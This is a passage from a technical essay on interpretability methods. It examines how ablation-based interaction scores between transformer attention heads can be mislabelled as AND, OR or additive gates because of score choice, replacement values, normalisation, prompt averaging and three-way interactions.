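| 1.3 and 1.1 | 1.50 | 0.64 | 0.64 | −1.50 |
| 1.0 and 1.1 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.64 | −0.74 |

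Ablating heads 0.1 and 0.2 together does 0.73 of damage, about half as much as ablating 0.1 alone (1.51 here, and 1.49 on average over five trained copies of the model). No ideal gate behaves like this. In an AND, the second ablation does no further damage, but here it undoes about half of the damage from the first.

An error in the experiment could explain the pattern. In all four same-layer pairs, the joint damage equals the smaller single damage to within rounding. The study would have found this if its code had switched off only the less important head, which could happen if the second change to a layer overwrote the first. None of the 11 pairs in different layers shows such a match. The published numbers aren't enough to prove that the code made this mistake, but someone should repeat the four measurements before drawing conclusions from them.

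As evidence that these pairs are redundant, the study reports that heads in the same layer have similar average outputs, with cosine similarities of 0.81 to 0.95 (1 means the same direction). But redundant heads would have positive interactions no matter how similar their outputs were.

### Two causes at once, or one in reserve

Different kinds of wiring can also produce an OR. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, distinguishes overdetermination from preemption with a standard example from philosophy, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. If the rocks hit at the same moment and either would have broken the bottle, its breaking is overdetermined. If Suzy's rock arrives first, it preempts Billy's, which would have broken the bottle had Suzy missed.

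In a transformer, overdetermination would mean that two heads are both active and later layers limit their combined effect, while preemption would mean that one head is active and the other is a dormant backup. Both can give the same four scores, even if the second head is an imperfect substitute. Suppose A contributes 1 and B contributes 0.7, but later layers cap the total at 1. The score is 1 in the intact model, 0.7 without A, 1 without B and 0 without both. Now suppose there is no cap, and B contributes nothing when A is present and 0.7 when A is removed. The four scores are the same, so I is 0.7 in both cases.

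Restoring B in the corrupted run can show whether B is active or dormant, because restoring an active B recovers at least some of the behaviour, while restoring a dormant B has no effect.

Mueller classifies the backup heads in the IOI circuit as a case of preemption and notes that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Mueller expects that when several components have the same effect, their contributions will often add up, so each will still have a measurable effect.

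Preemption is partly serial, because a dormant backup has to respond to the loss of the main head, so it must be in a later layer, where the main head's output can affect it. In the IOI circuit, head 10.2 can respond to the loss of name movers 9.6 and 9.9. Heads 9.0 and 9.7, which Wang and colleagues also list as backups, are in the same layer as those two name movers and in an earlier layer than the third, 10.0. Their outputs therefore cannot change when the name movers are removed, which fits their near-zero interactions with the name movers.

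### What can establish the order of two heads

An attention head can only influence heads in later layers, and a head cannot read from token positions later than its own. Even if two heads meet these conditions, the later one may not use the earlier one's output.

A more direct check is to ablate A and see whether B's output or attention changes. If it doesn't, B isn't responding to A on those prompts. If it does, the change may still be irrelevant to the task, as some of the jet classifier's connections may be. One extra run can show whether it matters. The experimenter ablates A but holds B at its output from the intact model, so B cannot respond. The last column of this table gives the result for four ideal pairs:

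| Wiring | Intact | A ablated | B ablated | Both ablated | A ablated, B held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain from A to B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Parallel heads, both needed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Parallel heads, either enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Main head A, dormant backup B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two ANDs have the same scores as each other in the usual four runs, and so do the two ORs, but the fifth run distinguishes them. The effect of B's response is the score when A is ablated normally minus the fifth score. It is −1 for the chain, +1 for the backup and 0 for the two parallel pairs. In a real model, the size of this effect can depend on how it is measured. For example, if the experimenter puts B's altered output into a run where A still works, a cap in later layers can hide the effect of a backup.

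Heimersheim and Nanda recommend path patching for distinguishing mediation, in which A affects the output through B, from amplification, in which A affects the output directly and B reads A and strengthens its effect. Ablation alone can label both cases AND. Suppose A adds 1 to the score directly and B adds another 1 only when A works. Ablating A lowers the score by 2, ablating B lowers it by 1 and ablating both lowers it by 2, so I is −1, the same size as the smaller single damage. Patching only the direct path from A to the output would lower the score by 1 in this example, but would not change it if A acted only through B.

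*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) notes that an earlier head's output can enter a later head through its query, key or value. An ordinary AND label doesn't distinguish these three routes, but the study ablates them separately to find which ones a two-layer model needs for the IOI task.

A related approach divides the output among complete paths through the network. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) applies it to ViT-B/16, an image classifier with 12 heads in each block. Between two chosen blocks, a path either goes through one of the heads or bypasses them along the residual stream. Paths through the heads carry a large share of the output in the middle block, but most of the output bypasses the heads in blocks 1 and 10. Two heads in different blocks can therefore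 both contribute to the output even when the path joining them contributes little.

Even if A affects B and B affects the output, A may not affect the output through B. Mueller illustrates this with a hiker who sees a boulder rolling down a mountain, ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking saved the hiker's life, but the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. Mueller argues that such cases are likely to be common in neural networks, because an earlier component usually has many routes to a later one. To establish a chain, the experimenter has to change A's output along the whole path through B and measure the effect on the score.

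## When does the label depend on how the experiment was done?

A label can depend on the experiment as much as on the heads. Two heads whose contributions simply add can be labelled AND, OR or NOT, depending on how the experimenter scores the model and what replaces the heads' outputs. An experiment can also miss a real gate, for instance when the replacement is too similar to the original output, or when the results are averaged over prompts on which the heads behave differently.

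### Scores with a floor or a ceiling

Take again two heads that each add 2 to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", while the rest of the model adds 0. If the score is the probability of "Mary" as against "John", their interaction is no longer zero but 58% of the joint damage, which is enough for an OR. The same two heads get other labels if only the rest of the model changes:

| Rest of the model adds | Intact probability | Damage, either head | Damage, both | I | Label |
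|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.982 | 0.101 | 0.482 | +0.280 | OR |
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.381 | 0.762 | 0 | Additive |
| −4 | 0.500 | 0.381 | 0.482 | −0.280 | AND |

The false OR is a ceiling effect, because the intact probability is so close to 1 that losing one head hardly lowers it. The false AND is a floor effect. Losing one head already lowers the probability to 0.119, so losing the second can't lower it much further. Easy prompts therefore tend to produce false ORs, and hard prompts tend to produce false ANDs.

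Accuracy is worse because it measures only whether the right answer has a higher logit than the wrong one. Suppose the logit difference is 3 on every prompt and the two heads each add 2 to it. The model stays right without either head but goes wrong without both, so the pair looks like an ideal OR. If the logit difference is 1 instead, removing either head makes every answer wrong, so the pair looks like an ideal AND.

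The medical-model study, *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, shows how far the two kinds of score can diverge. It measures both accuracy and the margin, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of the strongest wrong one. In one model, MedGemma, flattening the weights of the top-ranked MLP anchor lowers the margin by 0.036, and the model answers 5 fewer of the 300 questions correctly. Flattening the top eight lowers the margin by 0.432, twelve times as much, but the model answers only 6 fewer correctly. Part of the discrepancy may come from the choice of questions, because the study measures margins only on those that the intact model answers correctly.

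If that filter were applied to accuracy, no pair could be labelled NOT. The intact model would already be right on every question, so accuracy could only fall, and no head could appear to suppress another.

With more than two possible answers, the experimenter also has to choose which wrong answer to compare with the right one. The medical study picks the strongest wrong answer in the intact model and keeps it for every run. If a different wrong answer overtakes it after an ablation, this fixed margin understates the damage. But choosing the strongest wrong answer afresh in each run can create an interaction. Suppose the intact model's logits are 5 for the right answer, 0 for the strongest wrong answer and −3 for a third answer, and two heads each lower the third answer's logit by 2. Removing one head raises that logit to −1, which leaves the margin at 5. Removing both raises it to 1, which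 lowers the updated margin to 4. The pair is therefore an ideal OR under the updated margin, but removing either or both heads has no effect on the fixed margin.

### What replaces the head's output

The three common ablations measure different effects. Setting a head's output to zero measures the effect of the entire output, including any part that is the same on every prompt. Replacing the output with an average measures only the effect of what is particular to this prompt. Replacing it with the head's output from another prompt measures only the effect of what differs between the two prompts.

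To see how this affects a label, suppose the score is x·y, where heads A and B contribute x and y. Both contributions equal 1 on the clean prompt, and ablating a head changes its contribution to r. Ablating either head alone then causes damage of 1 − r, and the interaction is −(1 − r)².

| Replacement value r | Damage, either head | Damage, both | I | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | AND |
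| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.64 | −0.16 | Unclassified |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.19 | −0.01 | Additive |

As the replacement activation gets closer to the original, the damage from ablating each head alone shrinks in proportion to the distance, but the interaction between the heads shrinks with the square of the distance. A mild ablation therefore makes pairs more likely to be labelled additive.

The result on curvature from the previous section, by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, is a general version of this. For one head M and everything that bypasses it, the interaction effect INT, which has the opposite sign to I, is

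INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

Here δ_M is the change in the head's output between the clean and corrupted prompts, and δ_B is the change in the bypass. H̄ describes the curvature of the later computation. It is the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to the residual stream, averaged over the region between the four runs. It follows that

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · (largest curvature in that region)

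The interaction is zero if the head or its bypass doesn't change. It is also zero, at any distance, if the later computation only adds the effects of the two changes.

Measurements on the IOI circuit agree with the formula. Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the replacement for six heads from the clean output to the corrupted one, and the size of INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved. The sign depended on the head's role. It was negative for name mover 9.9 and positive for S-inhibition head 8.6.

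The corrupted prompt matters for the same reason. If it only swaps the two names, it still contains a repeated name, so the outputs of the heads that signal a repeat barely change. The interactions nearly disappear, which is why ablation and restoration rank the heads so similarly in this case. A researcher who used only swapped names would probably label heads 5.5 and 8.6 additive, although the pair has the strongest AND-like interaction in the circuit when the corrupted prompt has no repeated name.

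Interactions are also rare in models built as test cases. Tracr compiles hand-written programs into transformer weights. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 Tracr programs and found that in 99 of them, INT was below 0.00001 in size for every component and input pair. Tracr stores each variable in a separate part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. An interaction occurs only when an operation combines the ablated component's output with something else that the corrupted input changes, such as when it compares two counts. Testing a labelling method on these programs therefore covers few of the interactions that trained models contain.

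The choice of ablation doesn't always matter much. For the six pairs among the first four MLPs in the greater-than circuit, replacing outputs with averages gives interactions with the same sign as replacing them with outputs from another prompt, even though no actual prompt produces the average. The sizes differ more. The interaction between MLPs 2 and 3 is 0.134 with averages and 0.087 with outputs from another prompt.

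### Removing a contribution or reversing it

Zeroing a component and replacing its output can give different results even when components don't interact. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, considers components whose contributions to the score add. Zeroing a component changes the score by its contribution on that prompt, while inserting its output from another prompt changes the score by the difference between its contributions on the two prompts. Either change can be large when the other is small. Khemais constructs a case in which replacing any single component's output flips the model's answer, but zeroing any single component does not.

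The same construction gives opposite labels with slightly different numbers. Suppose each of two heads adds 0.6 to the logit difference on the clean prompt and −1 on the other prompt, while the rest of the model adds −0.2. The model answers correctly when the total is positive.

| Run | Heads set to zero | Heads replaced from the other prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1.0 (right) | 1.0 (right) |
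| One head ablated | 0.4 (right) | −0.6 (wrong) |
| Both heads ablated | −0.2 (wrong) | −2.2 (wrong) |

The pair is an ideal OR when we set the heads' outputs to zero and an ideal AND when we use replacement outputs instead, if we measure whether the model's answer is right. The interaction measured in logit differences is zero in both cases.

Khemais compares the two kinds of intervention on a real model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, in the weight-space ablation study. For each of five IOI sentence pairs, a search over 364 heads and MLPs picked six that together restored the clean answer in a corrupted run, recovering 67% to 100% of the difference between the two prompts. Khemais then set the same six to zero on the clean prompt. The two effects differed in every case, by 0.224 to 0.852 on a scale where 1 is full recovery. The comparison changes both the inserted values and the prompt that the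 rest of the model works on, so it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from each.

Editing the weights instead of the activations does not change the label. Khemais proves that deleting part of a single component's output through its weights gives exactly the same network state as deleting it during the run.

### Rescaling by normalisation

Transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer's attention and MLP parts read it, and again before computing the logits. Many newer models, including Qwen2.5, use root-mean-square normalisation, which turns the stream r into

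N(r) = γ · r / √(‖r‖²/d + ε)

where d is the number of entries in r, γ is a learned scale for each entry, and ε is a small constant. Ablating a head usually changes the length ‖r‖, so it changes the size of everything else in the stream too.

Dividing by the stream's total length can produce a NOT on its own. Suppose B writes 3 units in the direction that favors "Mary", A writes 12 units in a direction unrelated to the names, and the rest of the model writes 4 units in another unrelated direction. The three directions are at right angles to each other, and the score is the "Mary" part divided by the stream's total length.

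| Run | Length of the stream | Score | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 13 | 0.23 | |
| A ablated | 5 | 0.60 | −0.37 |
| B ablated | 12.6 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Both ablated | 4 | 0 | 0.23 |

A contains no information about the names, and it would shrink any other head's contribution by the same factor as B's. It still appears to be an ideal suppressor of B, because the interaction is 0.37, exactly the size of the improvement from ablating A.

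Few single heads are likely to make up that much of the stream. Removing a head that supplies 1% of the squared length, at right angles to the rest, changes the scale by only 0.5%. To change it by 5%, the head would have to supply about 9%. Normalisation is therefore a bigger concern for groups of heads and for heads with unusually large outputs. The experimenter can test for it by holding the final scale factor at its intact value in all four runs. If the interaction disappears, it came from that final rescaling.

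Rescaling also happens inside the network. Khemais shows that ablating a head generally changes the output of the MLP in the same layer, because that MLP reads the normalised stream after the head has written to it. The MLP doesn't affect the attention heads in its own layer, because they run before it.

### Averages that hide opposite gates

An interaction averaged over prompts can be zero even though the pair interacts on every one of them. Here the heads form an ideal AND on half the prompts and an ideal OR on the other half:

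| Prompts | D(A) | D(B) | D(A,B) | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Second half | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The averages exactly match those of two additive heads that each contribute half a point. A larger sample only makes the wrong label look more certain. With 2,000 prompts, the 95% interval for I runs from about −0.04 to 0.04, within a 5% tolerance.

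Something like this may happen in GPT-2 small. The backup head 10.10 has an average interaction of −0.015 with the three name movers, so it counts as additive. But the confidence interval that Vaidyanathan and colleagues report for 1,000 prompts implies a standard deviation of about 0.26. If the values are roughly normally distributed, the interaction falls outside the ±0.18 tolerance on about half the prompts. Some of that spread will come from the randomly drawn replacement prompts rather than from differences in how the heads work.

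Grouping prompts by template before averaging can help. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite research in which the IOI circuits of individual prompts fall into recurring families, and other research in which the standard IOI circuit fails systematically on some kinds of ordinary input. The names in the prompts can also matter. Khemais's five searches in Qwen2.5 selected 18 different components, and only one, head 25.9, appeared in all five circuits.

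However, a difference between groups of prompts doesn't prove that the mechanism differs. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task, varying how common the copied tokens were in the training data. The circuits contained different connections, but those found with one group of tokens also worked for the others. Repeating the search with the same group also gave different connections. If a pair is AND on one template and additive on another, the experimenter should first check how often the label changes between two samples from the same template.

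### Ratios with a small denominator

The medical study's joint ablations of attention heads and MLP anchors show how unstable the ratio of the interaction to the summed single damages can be:

| Model | Sum of single damages | I | I ÷ sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaMed-8B | 7.628 | −1.806 | −0.237 |
| BioMed-L3 | 3.820 | −0.360 | −0.094 |
| AlphaMed-7B | 1.613 | −0.228 | −0.141 |
| AFM-OpenMed | 0.180 | +0.122 | +0.678 |
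| Meditron | 0.166 | −0.007 | −0.042 |

AFM-OpenMed has by far the largest ratio, although its interaction is a fifteenth the size of AlphaMed-8B's. An error of 0.1 in the joint damage would change AFM-OpenMed's ratio by 0.56 and AlphaMed-8B's by 0.01. The sum of the single damages can be small even when each one is not. In Meditron, ablating the heads raises the margin by 0.234 and ablating the anchors lowers it by 0.400, so the two effects largely cancel.

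Each value is also a single measurement with no estimate of its variability, so even the signs of the smaller interactions are uncertain. Dividing by the intact score is safer because that score is well above zero whenever the model can do the task.

### Is a head the right unit?

All these choices assume that a head is a meaningful part to remove, but a computation may be spread across several heads, and one head may take part in several computations.

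Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, found the first situation in a small four-layer language model. They split its weight matrices into simple pieces, chosen so that the model needs only a few of them on any input. In the attention layer they studied, every piece of the query and key weights spanned more than one head.

One head in that layer looks like a standard previous-token head, with most of its attention on the token just before. Several other heads in the layer also attend to that token, but less. Ablating one piece of the query weights sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended to them strongly, while ablating any other query piece made no distinguishable difference. Pairwise head ablation would treat each head's part of this shared computation as a separate unit and label how the parts relate. The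 heads may still differ in what they copy, since Bushnaq and colleagues found weak evidence that they read different information from the tokens they attend to.

The smaller pieces can also make an AND explicit. Before the softmax, an attention score is a sum of terms. Each term multiplies the contribution of one query piece by that of one key piece, so it is zero if either piece is missing.

*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* covers both situations. It studies transformers trained on sequences generated by several independent hidden factors, so the correct computation is known in advance. Each factor has its own part of the residual stream, but the heads don't have to divide up the same way, because correct predictions depend only on their combined output. Some heads specialise in one factor, some share a factor with other heads, and some handle several factors. Two models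 could therefore carry out the same computation even though their pairs of heads get different labels.

A head with several functions causes the same problem as a mixed set of prompts. Suppose one of head A's functions forms an AND with head B, and another forms an OR with B of equal strength. If their effects on the score add, ablating all of A gives an interaction of zero.

### Checks for a reported label

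Researchers can rule out most of these artefacts with a few extra runs and a fuller report:

- The label should appear in the logit difference, with the competing answer fixed in advance. An interaction that appears only in probability or accuracy may come from a floor or ceiling.
- It should hold with at least two kinds of replacement, such as an average and the output from another prompt.
- The corrupted prompt should remove the information that the heads are supposed to handle. If both single damages are close to zero, "additive" may only mean that the replacement changed too little.
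- The interaction should survive when the final normalisation scale stays at its intact value.
- Most individual prompts should have an interaction of the same sign, both overall and within each template.
- The report should include all four average scores and an interval for I, so that readers can apply their own sign convention and cut-offs.
- The cut-offs should work on pairs that played no part in choosing them. In small networks trained on a synthetic task, Khemais found a gap in the size of the interaction that cleanly separated 14 sets of ablations into those that an additive model described well and those it didn't. The separation failed on 25 further sets from the same networks, and only a strong correlation between the two measures remained.

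## What do pairwise labels miss when three or more heads interact?

A label for heads A and B describes how they interact while every other head is working. Ablating a third head, C, can change that interaction, so the same pair may be OR in the intact model and AND without C. Three heads can also form a gate in which ablation causes no damage until all three are removed, so ablating them in pairs will never reveal it.

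### Adding a third head

To measure how three heads interact, the experimenter runs the model eight times on the same prompts: intact, with each head ablated, with each pair ablated, and with all three ablated. The third-order interaction is

I(A,B,C) = D(A,B,C) − D(A,B) − D(A,C) − D(B,C) + D(A) + D(B) + D(C)

This is the amount by which ablating C changes the interaction between A and B. In a model that already lacks C, ablating A does further damage of D(A,C) − D(C), ablating B does D(B,C) − D(C), and ablating both does D(A,B,C) − D(C). The interaction between A and B is then

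D(A,B,C) − D(A,C) − D(B,C) + D(C)

Subtracting the ordinary I(A,B), which is D(A,B) − D(A) − D(B), from its value when C is removed gives the formula for I(A,B,C). The formula is symmetric in the three heads, so I(A,B,C) is also the change in I(A,C) when B is removed, and in I(B,C) when A is removed.

I(A,B,C) is also the error in predicting the joint damage from pairs, measured as actual minus predicted damage. The prediction adds the three single damages and the three pair interactions, which gives D(A,B) + D(A,C) + D(B,C) − D(A) − D(B) − D(C).

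Third-order interactions are harder to measure than pairwise ones. The calculation combines eight average scores instead of four, so if each has an independent standard error of 0.1, the result has a standard error of 0.28 rather than 0.2. Mild ablations also shrink pair interactions more than single damages, and third-order interactions most of all. If the score is x·y·z and ablation changes each head's contribution from 1 to r, I(A,B,C) is (1 − r)³. With r = 0.6, that is 0.064, compared with 0.4 for each single damage and −0.16 for each pair interaction.

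### Joint damage as a sum over subsets

The definition extends to a set T of any size:

I(T) = sum of (−1)^(|T| − |R|) · D(R) over all subsets R of T

Here |T| is the number of heads in T, and the damage from ablating nothing is zero. For a single head, I(T) is just its damage. The joint damage of any set S is then the sum of the interactions of all its subsets:

D(S) = sum of I(T) over all non-empty subsets T of S

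Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove this by counting how often each damage D(R) appears on the right-hand side. It appears once, with alternating signs, for every set T that contains R and lies within S. If S has k heads that R lacks, the signs add up to (1 − 1)ᵏ, which is zero unless k = 0, so every term except D(S) cancels.

For ten heads, the sum has 1,023 terms. Ten are single-head damages, 45 are pair interactions, and the other 968 are interactions among three or more heads.

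The expansion also shows what an interaction between two groups contains. It is the sum of every term with at least one head from each group. For the three name movers and eight backups in the IOI circuit, that makes 1,785 terms, of which only 24 are pairs of heads. A group can therefore have a large interaction even when the individual pairs do not. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested each backup head with name mover 9.9 alone and with all three name movers together. Five of the eight are shown here:

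| Backup head | I with 9.9 alone | I with all three name movers |
|---|---|---|
| 11.2 | 0.008 | 0.596 |
| 10.2 | 0.146 | 0.260 |
| 10.6 | 0.060 | 0.097 |
| 11.9 | 0.017 | 0.066 |
| 10.10 | 0.050 | −0.015 |

Head 11.2 has almost no interaction with 9.9, so a researcher who tested only that pair would label it additive. The remaining 0.588 comes from the head's pair interactions with 9.6 and 10.0, three third-order terms and one fourth-order term. The published measurements don't separate these contributions.

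The order of an interaction also depends on how the experimenter divides the model into components. *Mechanistic Tomography* shows this with small transformers that Tracr compiled to detect the letter A followed by B. If the components are "the previous token is A" and "the current token is B", their separate effects explain only about half the variance in the detector's output, and adding their product explains all of it. If the finished detector is one of the components, no interaction term is needed. Similarly, treating two heads of a three-head gate as one component makes the gate two-part, and a single joint ablation can then reveal it.

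### Three heads and a threshold

Suppose three heads each add 1 to the input of a later neuron, and the score is 1 if that input reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. Any one head is enough to reach a threshold of 1, any two are enough to reach a threshold of 2, and a threshold of 3 requires all three.

| Gate | Damage, one head | Damage, two heads | Damage, all three | I for each pair | Joint damage predicted from pairs | I(A,B,C) |
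|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Any two enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | +1 | 3 | −2 |
| All three needed | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |

If any one of three heads is enough to perform a task, ablating one or two of them does no damage, because a working head remains. All three pairs are labelled additive, just as they would be if the heads had nothing to do with the task. Only ablating all three together distinguishes the two cases. A researcher who searched for backup heads by ablating pairs would therefore miss every function that has two backups.

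If any two of three heads are enough to produce a behaviour, all three pairs look like ideal ORs. The labels suggest that either head in a pair can do the job alone, but it also needs the third head. Pairwise analysis also overestimates the effect of removing all three heads. It predicts a loss of 3 because each pair interaction counts the loss of the same behaviour, but the largest possible loss is 1.

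If the model needs all three heads, every pair is correctly labelled AND, but adding up the pairwise results gives the wrong total damage. The three single damages sum to 3 and the three interactions to −3, which predicts that ablating all three heads does no damage, when it actually does a damage of 1. The error grows with the number of heads. For an AND of four, the four single damages of 1 and six interactions of −1 predict that ablating all four would raise the score by 2.

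Ablating C changes the label of A and B in all three gates:

| Gate | Label of A and B, C intact | Label of A and B, C ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Any one enough | Additive, no damage | OR |
| Any two enough | OR | AND |
| All three needed | AND | Additive, no damage |

In the middle row, ablating C leaves no spare head, so the model needs both A and B. In the last row, ablating C already destroys the behaviour, so A and B contribute nothing.

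The sign of I(A,B,C) doesn't identify the gate, since it is +1 both when any one head is enough and when all three are necessary. The single damages separate those two cases, as they separate OR from NOT for pairs.

Restoring heads in a corrupted run detects some interactions that ablating pairs misses. If any one of three heads is enough, restoring a single head brings the whole behaviour back. Restoring one or two heads of a three-head AND has no effect, but ablation detects that gate. Even using both experiments, pairwise analysis can miss interactions in larger groups. Suppose there are five heads and any three are enough. Ablating two leaves three, so the score doesn't fall. Restoring two when all five are corrupted is not enough, so the score doesn't rise. All ten pairs look irrelevant in both experiments, although the five heads together produce the entire behaviour.

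### Parity, and why the starting point matters

The parity of three on/off inputs is 1 if an odd number of them are on and 0 otherwise, so switching any one input flips it. Aghilar and colleagues use parity to prove a limit on methods that summarise each pair with one signed number. In their example, each input is equally likely to be on or off, and a missing input takes a random value with the same odds. Fixing one or two inputs at their true values leaves the expected output at 1/2, because any input still missing could flip the parity. Fixing all three moves the expected output to 0 or 1, so the whole effect, ±1/2, belongs to the triple rather than to any single input or pair.

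The pair scores in the theorem are extensions of the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's payoff among its members. It averages what each member adds over all the orders in which the team could assemble. The extensions score pairs by what two members add together beyond their separate contributions. For parity, this extra amount is zero when the third input is missing and ±1/2 when it is present. Different indices weight those two situations differently:

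| Index | Score for each pair |
|---|---|
| Shapley–Taylor, reporting sets of up to three | 0 |
| Shapley interaction index | ±1/4 |
| Shapley–Taylor, reporting sets of up to two | ±1/6 |

The Shapley interaction index gives the two situations equal weight, so each pair gets half of ±1/2. A reader who saw only those scores would conclude there were three pairwise interactions.

The Shapley–Taylor index gives pairs different scores depending on the largest set size its user chooses to report. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) defines the index so that it scores smaller sets with all other inputs missing and averages the scores of the largest sets over random orders of the inputs. If the index reports triples, each pair gets zero and the triple gets the whole effect. If it stops at pairs, the third input comes before the other two in a third of the orders, so each pair gets a third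 of ±1/2. Aghilar and colleagues list this index among those that return zero, which is true only if it also reports triples.

*Faith-Shap* (2022) criticises the Shapley–Taylor rule because the scores it gives smaller sets ignore what happens in larger groups that contain them. An index can keep a three-way effect out of the pair scores or spread it over them, but either way, the pair scores alone don't show that three inputs were involved.

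Aghilar and colleagues propose replacing the single number with their profile of uniqueness, redundancy and synergy for each input. In the parity example, every input has a synergy of 1/2 and zero uniqueness and redundancy, which correctly shows that it matters only in combination. But each input of a two-input parity has the same profile, so the profile doesn't show how many partners an input has. Aghilar and colleagues describe the theorem as showing an exact failure in this one example, not a general impossibility.

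The zero doesn't carry over to pairwise ablation, which starts from the intact model. Suppose three heads are all on and the score is their parity, which is 1. Ablation could either switch a head off or replace its state at random:

| | Switched off | Replaced at random (expected value) |
|---|---|---|
| Score, intact | 1 | 1 |
| Score, one head ablated | 0 | 1/2 |
| Score, two heads ablated | 1 | 1/2 |
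| Score, all three ablated | 0 | 1/2 |
| I for each pair | −2 | −1/2 |
| I(A,B,C) | +4 | +1/2 |

When ablation switches heads off, each pair has an interaction of −2, because ablating either head alone does 1 unit of damage and ablating the other as well undoes it. That interaction is too large for an AND, so the pair stays unclassified. When ablation randomizes the heads instead, each pair fits an ideal AND at half size, because one random input is enough to make the result random.

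On a single prompt, the pair scores are therefore zero only if replacements are random and every input is missing at the starting point. Averaging over prompts can also give zero. With random replacement, each pair has an interaction of +1/2 on prompts with a parity of 0, which cancels the −1/2 from the other prompts. The interactions don't cancel if the score measures whether the model gives the right answer, because random inputs then lower the score on every prompt.

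### Evidence from the IOI circuit

A pair's interaction depends on which other heads are working only if three or more heads interact. In Aghilar and colleagues' measurements of ten IOI heads, the interaction between two name movers can be positive or negative depending on which of the other eight heads are working. For two S-inhibition heads, it ranges from −0.200 to 0.039 on average. Noise exaggerates such extremes, but it is unlikely to explain the name movers' change of sign, because the same procedure gave hardly any positive interactions between S-inhibition heads and earlier heads.

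*Mechanistic Tomography* provides a more direct measurement, for whole groups of heads. After accounting for the three pairwise interactions between the name movers, the backups and the negative name movers, it finds a three-way residual of 0.319 with average ablation (95% interval 0.215 to 0.439) and 0.601 with zero ablation (0.417 to 0.790). The paper doesn't spell out the formula. If the residual is the third-order interaction, it gives the change in each pair of groups when the third group is gone:

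| Groups | Third group | I, average ablation: third group intact → ablated | I, zero ablation: third group intact → ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers and negative name movers | Backups | 1.83 → 2.15 | 1.68 → 2.28 |
| Name movers and backups | Negative name movers | 1.08 → 1.40 | 1.27 → 1.87 |
| Backups and negative name movers | Name movers | 0.50 → 0.82 | 0.52 → 1.12 |

The three-way effect strengthens the pairwise pattern, and no interaction changes sign. The largest relative change is between the backups and the negative heads. Copy suppression could explain this, because the backups write more in favor of "Mary" when the name movers are gone, which gives the negative heads more to suppress.

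The size of the residual is less certain than its sign. The residual nearly doubles when zero ablation replaces average ablation, while the largest pairwise interaction changes by only 8%. Under zero ablation, the residual is also larger than the interaction between the backups and the negative heads, so there is no better reason to leave it out than to leave out that pair.

Pairwise interactions also don't fully predict the effects of partial ablations. Adding all three to a model with separate effects for each group lowers its average error on held-out combinations from 0.386 to 0.236, and the resulting model explains 91% of the variance. The remaining 9% may include the three-way interaction, but it could also come from differences between heads in the same group, since the interaction terms depend only on how many heads are ablated in each group.

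### When small interactions add up

We can total the interactions within the IOI circuit from Vaidyanathan and colleagues' results. The damages from ablating its 26 heads one at a time add up to 5.66, but ablating all 26 together does damage of 4.75. By the expansion, the interactions among the heads, from pairs up to all 26, must sum to −0.91.

The 44 measured interactions between an S-inhibition head and either a head that detects the repeated name or a negative name mover sum to −0.87. This is close to the total for all interactions in the circuit, but only because the omitted terms nearly cancel. Those terms cover 281 of the circuit's 325 pairs and every larger set. They include the interaction of 1.52 between head 10.7 and the three name movers as a group, and the backups' eight interactions with the same group, which total 1.06. The other omitted terms must therefore add up to about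 −2.6.

The interaction of −2.52 between the circuit and the other 118 heads combines even more terms, one for every set with at least one head from each side, from pairs up to all 144 heads. If the 3,068 such pairs alone accounted for the total, their average interaction would be −0.0008, over 200 times smaller in magnitude than a tolerance of 0.18. Every pair could then count as additive despite the large total. The total could also come from a few large interactions among many heads. A single joint ablation of each side can't distinguish these explanations.

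Interactions don't always matter this much. *Mechanistic Tomography* also tests Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct by pushing its residual stream along eight directions, one in each of eight layers, and measuring how the model's tendency to refuse requests changes. On 128 held-out combinations of pushes, an additive model explains 98.3% of the variance. Adding a product term for each of the 28 pairs of directions raises this only to 98.4%. However, these pushes are moderate rather than complete ablations, and weaker interventions shrink interactions more than single effects.

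### Does subadditive damage rule out gates?

When ablating heads together does less damage than the sum of the damages from ablating each one alone, the result is often interpreted as redundancy. This interpretation becomes a bigger problem with larger groups. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) compares ablating five induction heads, ablating the rest of the "community" of heads that contains them, and ablating the whole community. In the four models where the five heads matter on their own, the damages from ablating the two parts separately add up to well over the damage from ablating the whole community. The paper describes the parts as overlapping heavily.

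As with pairs, that overlap doesn't mean the parts are substitutes. A community that contains both induction heads and the previous-token heads they depend on could give the same result. A floor effect could also contribute. In Pythia-2.8B, one of the models in the study, the community contains 443 of the 1,024 heads, and ablating it destroys 97.1% of the measured effect. If ablating each part alone also destroys most of the effect, the separate damages will sum to more than the damage from ablating the whole community.

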